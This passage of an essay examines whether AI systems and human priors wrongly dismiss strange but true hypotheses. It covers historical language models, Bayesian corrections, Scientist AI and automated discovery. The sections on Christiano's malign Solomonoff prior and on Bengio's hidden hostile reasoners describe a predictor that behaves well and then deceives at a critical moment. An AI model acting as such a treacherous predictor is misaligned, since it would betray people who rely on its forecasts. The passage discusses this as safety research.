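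They also tested whether talkie could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples. It succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Given a function that disguises a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the function that recovers the message. That suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, though far less than coming up with relativity would require.

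### Small models and leaked text

Luo and colleagues asked the historical models about events before and after their cutoff dates. An event from before the cutoff counted as recalled if the model gave the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. For later events, they also reported results without requiring the year, because any correct detail suggests that text from after the cutoff had leaked into the training data.

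| Model | Text ends | Weights | Earlier events recalled | Later events described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% | 0.2% |

The figures are for versions tuned to answer questions. Even talkie recalled only about a third of the earlier events, so none of these models has the knowledge of its period that an educated person had then. The untuned TypewriterLM scored 43 per cent on a multiple-choice test of easy school science, where guessing would score about 25. If such a model failed to discover relativity, the failure would mostly reflect its size and training.

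Success would also be hard to interpret, because a model may have been trained on text from after its cutoff date. Talkie's filters missed text about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a volume whose library record gave the year its series began instead of the year the volume appeared. In the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla warns that the training data for his standard base model contains some text from after 1900, and describes a separate version that he trained to exclude it.

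Even a few years' difference in the training texts can matter. According to another of his model cards, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, one version was trained on physics texts from as late as 1904. Max Planck had proposed in December 1900 that hot objects exchange energy in fixed amounts. If that version stated that light comes in packets of energy, it might have inferred this from the experiments or drawn it from a text that discussed Planck.

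As with Mrs Stewart's cards, a remarkable result also makes the dull explanation more likely. Suppose an observer gives a small model one chance in a thousand of making a discovery unaided, and one chance in a hundred of repeating a leaked answer. If the model then states the discovery, the observer should put the probability that it made the discovery unaided at about 9 per cent. Filtering leaked answers out of the training data more thoroughly would help to rule out the second explanation much more than repeating the question.

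A historical model can also pick up modern attitudes without learning any later facts. The developers of talkie trained it to hold a conversation partly by rewarding answers that a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated highly, and they acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour in modern ways. A modern judge could teach a historical model which ideas seem plausible today. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by limiting TypewriterLM's example answers to words from a historical source passage and a short list of common function words.

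Historical models are also difficult to compare with modern ones. Talkie has a modern twin, listed in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, with the same design and amount of training computation. But the twin learned from clean web pages, while talkie learned from error-filled machine transcriptions of old print. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, raw machine transcriptions gave only 30 per cent of the learning efficiency of text transcribed by people. A difference between the two models might therefore come from the date, the subject matter or the transcription errors. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, observe that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date.

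### An untried test on continental drift

Nobody appears to have tested a historical language model on continental drift, although two of the models have cutoff dates well suited to such a test. TypewriterLM's training text ends in 1913, a year after Wegener's first lecture on drift, and is in English, while Wegener wrote in German. It therefore probably contains a lot about sunken land bridges and almost nothing about moving continents. Talkie's training text runs to the end of 1930, so it may include the criticism of drift published in the 1920s.

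An experimenter could give both models the evidence about fossils, coastlines, ancient ice and floating crust, then measure the probability they assign to each explanation in several matched wordings. If talkie assigned drift a lower probability than TypewriterLM did, after allowing for their different sizes, that would suggest it had learned the critics' professional judgement. If both models assigned drift a high probability given the evidence, the prior against drift in the text would be weaker than the history suggests.

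Asking about likelihoods separately would reveal more. The experimenter could ask each model how surprising it would be, if continents had drifted, that nobody had found the force responsible by 1924. A model that rated this very surprising would be repeating Jeffreys's mistake. The test would also need strange claims that turned out false, such as N-rays, to check that the model wasn't just favouring unusual ideas.

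Leaks are a particular risk for this experiment. TypewriterLM's known leaks came through long-running series with old starting dates. A geological journal is that kind of series, and a single volume from the 1960s could give the model the answer.

### Can a language model make the jump?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that language models would fail the Einstein test however large they became. Zahavy follows the American philosopher Charles Peirce in distinguishing three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case. Induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact. Wegener used abduction when he saw that rocks on two coasts matched and supposed that the coasts had once been joined.

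Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and improving quickly at deduction, but argues that they are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produced general relativity. Einstein had little new data to generalise from. The one known failure of Newton's theory of gravity was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet. Experiments had also shown, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, but Newton's theory already allowed for this. Einstein also could not deduce his starting assumptions, because deduction has to start from assumptions. Zahavy thinks Einstein found them by imagining physical situations and how they would feel, and that a machine would need a realistic simulation of the physical world to do the same.

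In May 2026, four months after Zahavy's paper, an AI system disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made about eighty years earlier. By the end of October, AI had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Both results are deductions from accepted axioms, which Zahavy had said models might manage, so they don't refute his claim about new physical theories.

They do make it harder to separate deduction sharply from the jump to a new hypothesis. Finding a proof, unlike checking one, isn't mechanical. If a proof has a hundred steps and ten possible moves at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try, so a system that succeeds must guess well about which ideas will work. Choosing a construction because it would produce the desired result is at least similar to inventing a cause because it would explain a surprising fact.

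Zahavy's use of Einstein as the model for discovery is also open to question. Einstein had few anomalies to work from, but he had two successful theories, of electromagnetism and of gravity, that did not fit together. Looking for one theory to replace both could count as compression, the view of discovery that Zahavy rejects. Wegener is an even harder case for Zahavy. Wegener needed only an atlas and other people's publications, which a model could also read, and did not have to imagine the sensation of falling or moving. A model that could think of Wegener's hypothesis might still not take it seriously.

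### What a proof checker replaces

AI's success in mathematics is weaker evidence about strange hypotheses in geology or medicine, because mathematicians can accept a strange result without finding it plausible. A program such as Lean checks a proof the same way no matter how absurd the conclusion looks or who proposed it.

Bayes' rule shows why a disproof accepted by a reliable checker overwhelms almost any prior. Suppose a mathematician gives a conjecture one chance in a million of being false. She thinks an AI system would find a disproof one time in ten if the conjecture were false, and that a faulty disproof would get past the checker one time in a billion if it were true. An accepted disproof then has a Bayes factor of 0.1 / 10⁻⁹, or a hundred million, and shifts her odds from a million to one in favour of the conjecture to about a hundred to one against it. The checker's error rate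 limits how strong this evidence can be, as error did for Mrs Stewart, but the limit is very high, and anyone can raise it by running a second, independent checker.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture. Plausibility still influences which problems people work on and which approaches a system tries first, but it doesn't affect whether a finished proof is correct.

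No program can prove a claim about nature, because observations never entail a theory the way axioms entail a theorem. Another theory, perhaps one nobody has thought of, may predict the same observations. A proof assistant could confirm that a theory of drift implies magnetic stripes on the sea floor, but it could not confirm that the stripes exist.

Experiments are the nearest equivalent to a proof checker, but they are far slower and more expensive. A computer that checks a proof in a minute can get through ten thousand attempts in a week and keep the one that works, so bad guesses waste little time. Testing ten thousand hypotheses at £100,000 each would cost £1 billion, and some tests take years, as when doctors had to wait to see whether ulcers came back. A laboratory whose AI system proposes ten thousand hypotheses must therefore discard nearly all of them untested. If it leaves the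 choice to a model that learned from human writing and scored well by agreeing with experts, the model will probably first discard the hypotheses that experts find absurd.

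## Corrections that have been proposed

A laboratory that wants to avoid rejecting strange but true hypotheses can assign them higher probabilities, or keep the probabilities the same and change how it chooses what to test. Philosophers and statisticians worked on both approaches long before AI systems could propose thousands of hypotheses. No correction fixes all six failures, and some fix one while making another worse.

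### A floor under every stated hypothesis

Cromwell's rule forbids a prior of zero but allows one in a trillion. A stricter rule would set a floor, such as one in 10,000, for any seriously proposed hypothesis. If the hypothesis turned out to be true, its critics would lose at most 13.3 bits for having doubted it. A floor limits the damage from low priors, but it doesn't help with hypotheses that nobody has stated or whose predictions people misjudge.

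If every strange hypothesis gets a minimum prior of one in 10,000, ten thousand of them would use up all the probability, and an enthusiast could claim a large share by stating one idea in a thousand versions. A field can avoid this by reserving a fixed total, say 10 per cent, for strange hypotheses and giving the nth one proposed a prior of 0.1/(n(n + 1)). The first gets 5 per cent, the second 1.7 per cent and the thousandth about one in ten million, and the total never exceeds 10 per cent. If the truth turns out to be ordinary, the reserve adds at most 0.15 bits to the field's log loss. But a hypothesis proposed late gets a tiny prior however good it is.

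A floor on priors also encourages big promises. If no prior could be below one in 10,000, anyone who promised a discovery worth more than 10,000 times the cost of testing it would qualify for a test, as cold fusion easily would have.

### Room for hypotheses nobody has stated

In 1970 the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all to the list of hypotheses, namely that none of the others is true. In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) developed his idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism.

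In one example, a food inspector tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She expects 1 per cent of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes the precautions required by law and 20 per cent if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, if it is careless. If she started with even odds, she should now think the kitchen is over three million times more likely to be careless than careful. Instead, she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated and would turn positive on anything.

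Ordinary Bayesian updating has no step for adding this third hypothesis, contamination. In the open-minded version, the inspector takes its prior from the catch-all and keeps the odds between the two kitchens unchanged. Suppose she gives contamination 1 per cent and divides the rest equally between the kitchens, ignoring whatever remains in the catch-all. Contamination would make five positives certain, so its posterior is 98 per cent.

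The catch-all is harder to handle because "something else" makes no definite predictions and so has no definite likelihood. Suppose the inspector had given it 10 per cent at the start. After five positives, its posterior would be 99.9 per cent if the unknown hypotheses made that result certain, but 0.07 per cent if they gave it a chance of one in a million. Nobody can say which figure is right. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave the catch-all's prior and likelihood as symbols without values, or calculate everything on the assumption that one of the stated hypotheses is true. With either approach, the inspector can compare the stated hypotheses with each other but cannot say how probable any of them is outright. The method can include a new hypothesis once somebody thinks of it, but it doesn't help anyone think of one or show when to start looking.

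Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, found a more serious problem. An ordinary Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the truth will eventually make the right forecasts, but an open-minded one may not, even after the true hypothesis is on the list. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten and the list already includes that hypothesis. If people keep proposing new hypotheses that predict tails on the next toss, and each gets a posterior of 15 per cent, the forecast for tails will keep returning to at least 15 per cent when it should settle at 10 per cent.

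False hypotheses can easily get high posteriors because people can invent them to fit the data. If 50 coin tosses produce 45 heads, the true hypothesis assigns the exact sequence observed a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁸. A hypothesis that lists the 50 results assigns it a probability of one. Even with a prior of one in a million, the list would have a posterior of 92 per cent.

Sterkenburg and de Heide restore convergence by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and giving them no credit for old data. They treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted past results exactly as well as the existing forecast did, so it can gain only from new observations. This stops the invented lists, but it would also have blocked some strong scientific arguments. Wegener's fossils and traces of ice were old evidence when he proposed continental drift, and the hydrogen lines were old evidence when Pauli derived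 them from quantum mechanics. Under this rule, neither would have counted in favor of the new theory.

### A prior based on simplicity

A different way to limit invented explanations is to penalize length. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed treating each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs the data, and giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of

2^(−ℓ)

Each extra bit in a program halves its prior weight, so a program 20 bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of the weight. A program that just lists the data has to be about as long as the data, so it gets very little weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that this prior also solves the problem of new hypotheses. The set of all programs contains every hypothesis a computer could represent, so each has a prior before anyone thinks of it. In theory, a simplicity prior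 therefore repairs three failures, because the weights do not depend on how absurd a hypothesis sounds, no program gets zero weight, and no hypothesis a computer could represent is left out.

Solomonoff prediction is much less useful in practice, partly because a program's length depends on the programming language. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) compares a program that prints zeros forever with one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. In Python, the first takes two lines and the second takes six. But someone could design a language in which the second is shorter, and a person using that language would expect a one after ten zeros.

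Defenders reply that any two such priors eventually agree. If a 500-bit program can translate one language into another, switching languages adds at most 500 bits to the total log loss. An extra 500 bits is negligible over a billion observations but large over a few hundred, and disputes about strange hypotheses usually begin with little data.

Nobody can calculate the prior exactly either, because no program can find the shortest program for every possible string. Researchers have to use computable approximations, and Neth shows that these need not come to agree, so defenders lose the guarantee of agreement when they make the prior usable.

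Language models don't automatically favour the simplest explanation. Sun and Saparov (*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, 2025) gave seven models puzzles about invented categories and scored whether their explanations were the simplest that fitted the observations. A model might explain why several rats and squirrels are mammals with one rule for rats and another for squirrels, when the single rule "all rodents are mammals" covers both. The models found the simplest explanation more than 80 per cent of the time on the easiest puzzles, but on harder ones they often gave explanations that fitted the observations and were needlessly complicated.

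### Can a simple hypothesis be dangerous?

Christiano has argued that a simplicity prior might favour harmful hypotheses. Some short programs describe universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings could evolve in some of those universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that such beings might want to influence other universes, including one where people rely on this prior. They could simulate everything those people observe. A program that runs the beings' universe and outputs the simulated observations would then predict correctly for years, until the beings changed the output just before an important decision.

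The limit on log loss offers little protection. Suppose the honest program and the hostile one each have half the weight when the hostile one makes its false prediction. The forecaster still gives the true outcome a probability of at least one half, so it loses at most one bit, even if a decision based on the forecast is catastrophic.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) accepts part of this reasoning. A Solomonoff forecaster doesn't know that it is running on a computer, so it may give too much weight to strange explanations of its observations. But the post also points out that the hostile universe would have to be simple, evolve intelligence fairly quickly, have enormous computing power and contain beings who care about universes they can never visit. The hypothesis would also lose probability every time an important moment passed without interference. The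 post offers the guess that the prior is probably harmless in practice. It is unclear whether a practical approximation would have the same fault.

### Mixing human and simplicity priors

A designer who trusts neither the human prior nor the simplicity prior can average them. If the mixture gives weight w to the human prior and 1 − w to the simplicity prior, its total log loss on any series of observations is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than with the human prior alone, and at most log₂(1/(1 − w)) bits more than with the simplicity prior alone. With equal weights, both limits are 1 bit. The table uses invented priors to show the most extra log loss a forecaster can have from not believing the truth from the start.

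| The true hypothesis | Human prior alone | Simplicity prior alone | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary but long to state | 3 bits | 30 bits | 4 bits |
| Strange but short | 20 bits | 12 bits | 13 bits |
| Strange, short and "impossible" (human prior zero) | No limit | 12 bits | 13 bits |
| Strange and long | 20 bits | 40 bits | 21 bits |

The mixture corrects a zero prior with very little penalty. It helps less when the correct hypothesis is both counterintuitive and long to state, as may be the case in much of biology.

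The main objection is that mixing a simplicity prior with the human prior readmits hypotheses that the human prior was supposed to exclude. "A husky photo is a snowy photo" is a short hypothesis, and a program that contains a hostile reasoner may also be short. Reducing the weight on simplicity to 1 per cent lowers the log probability of these hypotheses by 6.6 bits, but it does the same to true hypotheses that seem strange, so no choice of weights can separate the two groups.

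### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a system called Scientist AI that would rely on simplicity more than human plausibility. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system that would have no goals and would only answer questions with probabilities. Its world model would propose causal theories, and its inference machine would answer questions by averaging over them. A theory's prior would fall exponentially with the number of bits needed to state it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version, which requires every causal model to have a prior above zero.

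The 2026 design also treats human opinion as something to explain. It would store most texts as claims that a certain person made at a certain time, not as facts about the world. The system would learn from Jeffreys's textbook that a geophysicist called continental drift impossible in 1924. It could explain this by supposing either that drift was impossible or that geophysicists of the time overestimated how much they knew about the Earth's interior.

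While several theories survive, the system doesn't have to choose one. It estimates the risk of an action as

P(harm) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

where the sum is over all the theories. If the result is above a set limit, the system advises against the action or declines to answer.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes a stricter method, which selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm, and uses only that theory's estimate of the risk. With enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk, provided the true theory had a prior above zero.

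Someone in Vienna in 1846 might have asked such a system whether a doctor could safely go straight from an autopsy to a birth. Under the bad-air theory, doing so would add 0.01 percentage points to the mother's risk of dying. Under the theory that hands carry disease, it would add 6 percentage points, roughly the difference between the two clinics' death rates.

| Posterior of the hands theory | Added risk under the likeliest theory | Average over both | Cautious theory |
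|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 6% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With a limit of 0.1 per cent, the average would have stopped the doctor even though the system rated the hands theory as probably wrong, which is an advantage over choosing one best Z. But neither method helps in the second row, where the strange theory is still too improbable to matter, or if the world model never generated that theory. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior or too little data can lead the system to wrong conclusions, and their safety argument doesn't cover mistakes of this kind.

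They address hidden hostile reasoners. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare and that training does not reward becoming one. They prove an upper bound on the chance of getting a dangerous predictor, but the bound is low only if these assumptions hold.

Nobody has made a scientific discovery with Scientist AI, and much of it remains a plan. The 2025 paper describes the choice of language for stating theories as an open question. Researchers have used the proposed methods for sampling theories only on short theories in narrow fields. Current language models may also be poor substitutes for the inference machine, because its probabilities must be consistent with one another. For instance, the probability of rain must equal the average of its probabilities under each possible cause,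 weighted by how likely each cause is. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that language models have broken even simpler rules in earlier tests, such as the rule that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone.

### Testing without believing

The philosopher Larry Laudan suggested in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists often don't need to improve their probability estimates, as the proposals above try to do. He distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. Scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems so far, but they can reasonably pursue a newer one that is solving problems faster. This addresses the problem of experiments that nobody runs because the hypothesis seems unlikely. However, someone must work on a hypothesis before anyone can judge its rate of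 progress. Lykoudis's antibiotic treatment for ulcers had no such record because nobody else tried it.

Expected value can justify a first test without any record. Suppose a hypothesis has a 1 per cent chance of being true and would be worth £50 million. A decisive trial costs £1 million, which is more than the expected gain of £500,000, so it isn't worth running on its own. A £20,000 pilot study would give a positive result 80 per cent of the time if the hypothesis were true and 5 per cent of the time if it were false. A laboratory plans to run the decisive trial only if the pilot is positive.

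- The chance of a true positive is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8 per cent.
- The chance of a false positive is 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95 per cent.
- The laboratory therefore pays for the trial 5.75 per cent of the time, and its expected total cost is £20,000 + £57,500 = £77,500.
- Its expected gain is 0.008 × £50 million = £400,000.

The plan is worth about £322,000 on average, even though the scientists are 99 per cent sure that the hypothesis is false. If the pilot is positive, they should pay for the trial even though they should still think the hypothesis 86 per cent likely to be false. The pilot is worth running for any prior above about one in 560. At a prior of one in a million, even a cheap pilot is a waste of money. Separating pursuit from belief therefore helps hypotheses that people consider unlikely, but not those they consider absurd.

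### Dividing the work

A whole profession can do better than a person who has to choose one project. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out that if scientists with the same evidence all work on the theory they think most probable, nobody will work on the alternatives. Suppose theory A has an 80 per cent chance of being true and its rival B has 20 per cent, and that n scientists working on the true theory have an n/(n + 10) chance of establishing it.

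| Scientists on A | Scientists on B | Chance that the field establishes the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 72.7% |
| 86 | 14 | 83.3% |
| 70 | 30 | 85.0% |

The last row shows the best possible division. The middle row shows the division if each scientist only wants credit for the discovery and everyone working on the true theory has an equal chance of getting it. Some scientists then move to B because A is crowded. As Kitcher had argued, scientists seeking credit divide the work almost as well as good planning would. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first also helps divide the work well.

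The same incentive fails to draw scientists to an absurd hypothesis. If B has a 1 per cent chance of being true, the first scientist to work on it has about a 0.09 per cent chance of success, compared with 0.9 per cent for each of the hundred working on A. Nobody will switch to B unless establishing it earns about ten times as much credit as establishing A. The models also assume that scientists know these probabilities, but scientists misjudged them for continental drift.

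Kevin Zollman studied how communication affects such choices in simulations published in 2007 and 2010. Each simulated scientist uses whichever of two treatments they currently think is better and learns from their own results and those of their contacts. When everyone sees everyone else's results, the group agrees sooner but settles on the worse treatment more often. If early results happen to make the better treatment look worse, the whole group sees them and abandons it, so no more evidence about it arrives.

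Suppose a true hypothesis has a 30 per cent chance of failing its first trial. If everyone hears about that trial and gives up, the field loses the hypothesis 30 per cent of the time. If five groups each run their own trial before hearing about the others, all five fail only 0.24 per cent of the time.

Zollman's example was the search for bacteria in the stomach. In 1954 the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer reported finding none in more than a thousand biopsies, and researchers largely dropped the search for decades. If fewer of them had heard of his study, some might have kept looking.

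Slower agreement also means that patients receive the worse treatment for longer. Zollman found that stubborn scientists and poor communication each protect a minority theory, but that together they keep a group divided for too long. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that communicating less helps mainly when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small samples and treatments that are almost equally good. On easier problems, sharing more is better.

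### Lotteries for grants

One correction that funders have tried is a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weakest proposals, sometimes fund the strongest outright, and draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used lots since 2013 to award small grants for unconventional ideas, and several European funders have run similar schemes.

Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and 20 grants. It funds the top ten and chooses the other ten by lottery from those ranked 11th to 40th. Boudreau and colleagues found a novelty penalty of 4.5 percentile points for each standard deviation of novelty. If that penalty moved a proposal from 18th place to 22nd or 23rd, it would get nothing under strict ranking but would have one chance in three under the lottery. Proposals ranked 11th to 20th would be worse off, because strict ranking would fund all of them and the lottery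 gives each only one chance in three.

A lottery therefore corrects small errors of judgement near the cut-off. It can't help a proposal that reviewers rank far below the cut-off because they find it absurd, as many geologists in 1926 might have ranked a study of continental drift. No one has shown that lotteries lead to more breakthroughs, and detecting such an effect would take many grants and many years.

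### Searching for surprise

AI systems can test many hypotheses against existing data with little effort, so they can test ones that people wouldn't. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that searches a dataset for results that surprise a language model. The system proposes a hypothesis, asks the model repeatedly whether it is true, analyses the data and asks again with the results. The change in belief is called Bayesian surprise. If 6 out of 30 answers support the hypothesis before the analysis and 27 do afterwards, the model's average belief has risen from 0.2 to 0.9. The system then concentrates on the lines of inquiry that have produced the largest changes, while still trying some new ones.

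When a system favors hypotheses that would most change a model's probability estimates if the data supported them, a low prior makes a hypothesis more attractive to test, not less. In a study with human judges, people also found two-thirds of the system's surprising discoveries surprising. This suggests that the measure isn't arbitrary, but also that many of the model's priors match people's.

A large change in belief may not indicate an important discovery. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) examined the system's results on a hurricane dataset and found that, in most cases, the evidence had lowered the model's agreement with the hypothesis. Refuting a conventional idea can score as highly as confirming an absurd one. The measure also fails when the model treats a strange result as an error, because its belief hardly changes and the search moves elsewhere.

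Another fault of the original system is that it keeps comparing new results with the model's initial beliefs. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026), experts checked the system's supposedly surprising hypotheses and found that 29.54 per cent of those in neuroscience and 25 per cent in social science followed from its earlier findings. A revised version updates the model's beliefs as it goes and looks for more varied hypotheses. It accumulated 30.62 per cent more surprise on average across five fields, though this still measures surprise to the model.

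The search doesn't take much compute. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) ran AutoDiscovery on 40 tasks and used an average of 111.6 model calls per task. But like learning the prior, the search can only use existing data.

### Different models, and experiments as judges

A laboratory could also use several AI models trained on different data and test any hypothesis that at least one of them rates as plausible. Suppose each model rejects a true but strange hypothesis 80 per cent of the time. If ten models make their mistakes independently, all of them reject it only 11 per cent of the time. If they were all trained on the same text, ten may be hardly better than one. The laboratory would also test more false hypotheses. If each of ten independent models accepts 5 per cent of them, the laboratory would test 40 per cent.

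The information that models exchange also matters. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated the eighteenth-century dispute over why things burn. Many chemists thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston, which should make the burnt material lighter. The rival theory was that burning takes up oxygen and makes the material heavier. Eight simulated scientists saw only how much gas the fire absorbed, and eight saw only the change in weight. When they shared only what each theory would predict, the gas group came to prefer phlogiston and the weight group oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups chose oxygen.

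This result appears to conflict with Zollman's because the two simulations involve different problems. In Zollman's, the same unlucky result can mislead everyone. In this one, half the scientists lack the decisive evidence and need to hear from those who have it. Both simulations give the scientists the correct option at the start, so neither shows how a group would come up with it.

The most direct way to reduce the influence of human judgments of plausibility is to select hypotheses by experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. In 2009 his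 group reported that Adam had tested twenty hypotheses about which genes produce thirteen enzymes, and that the results supported twelve of them. Of the corrections for AI systems, this one has the clearest record of discoveries.

Experiments may not correct an AI system's mistaken priors if the system chooses which experiments to run. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) recorded the probability a language-model agent assigned to each hypothesis before and after testing it. The agent never overturned a hypothesis to which it had given a prior above 0.7. Those priors may have been justified, or the agent may not have tested the hypotheses hard enough. If ten independent hypotheses each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, all ten would be true only 11 per cent of the time. A second system assigned to refute the hypotheses the first considers most likely could help show which explanation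 is right.

Adam avoided some of this because its designers had built in a method for choosing informative experiments. They had also decided what form a hypothesis could take. All twenty hypotheses linked a known kind of gene to a known kind of enzyme, and no biologist would have found any of them absurd.
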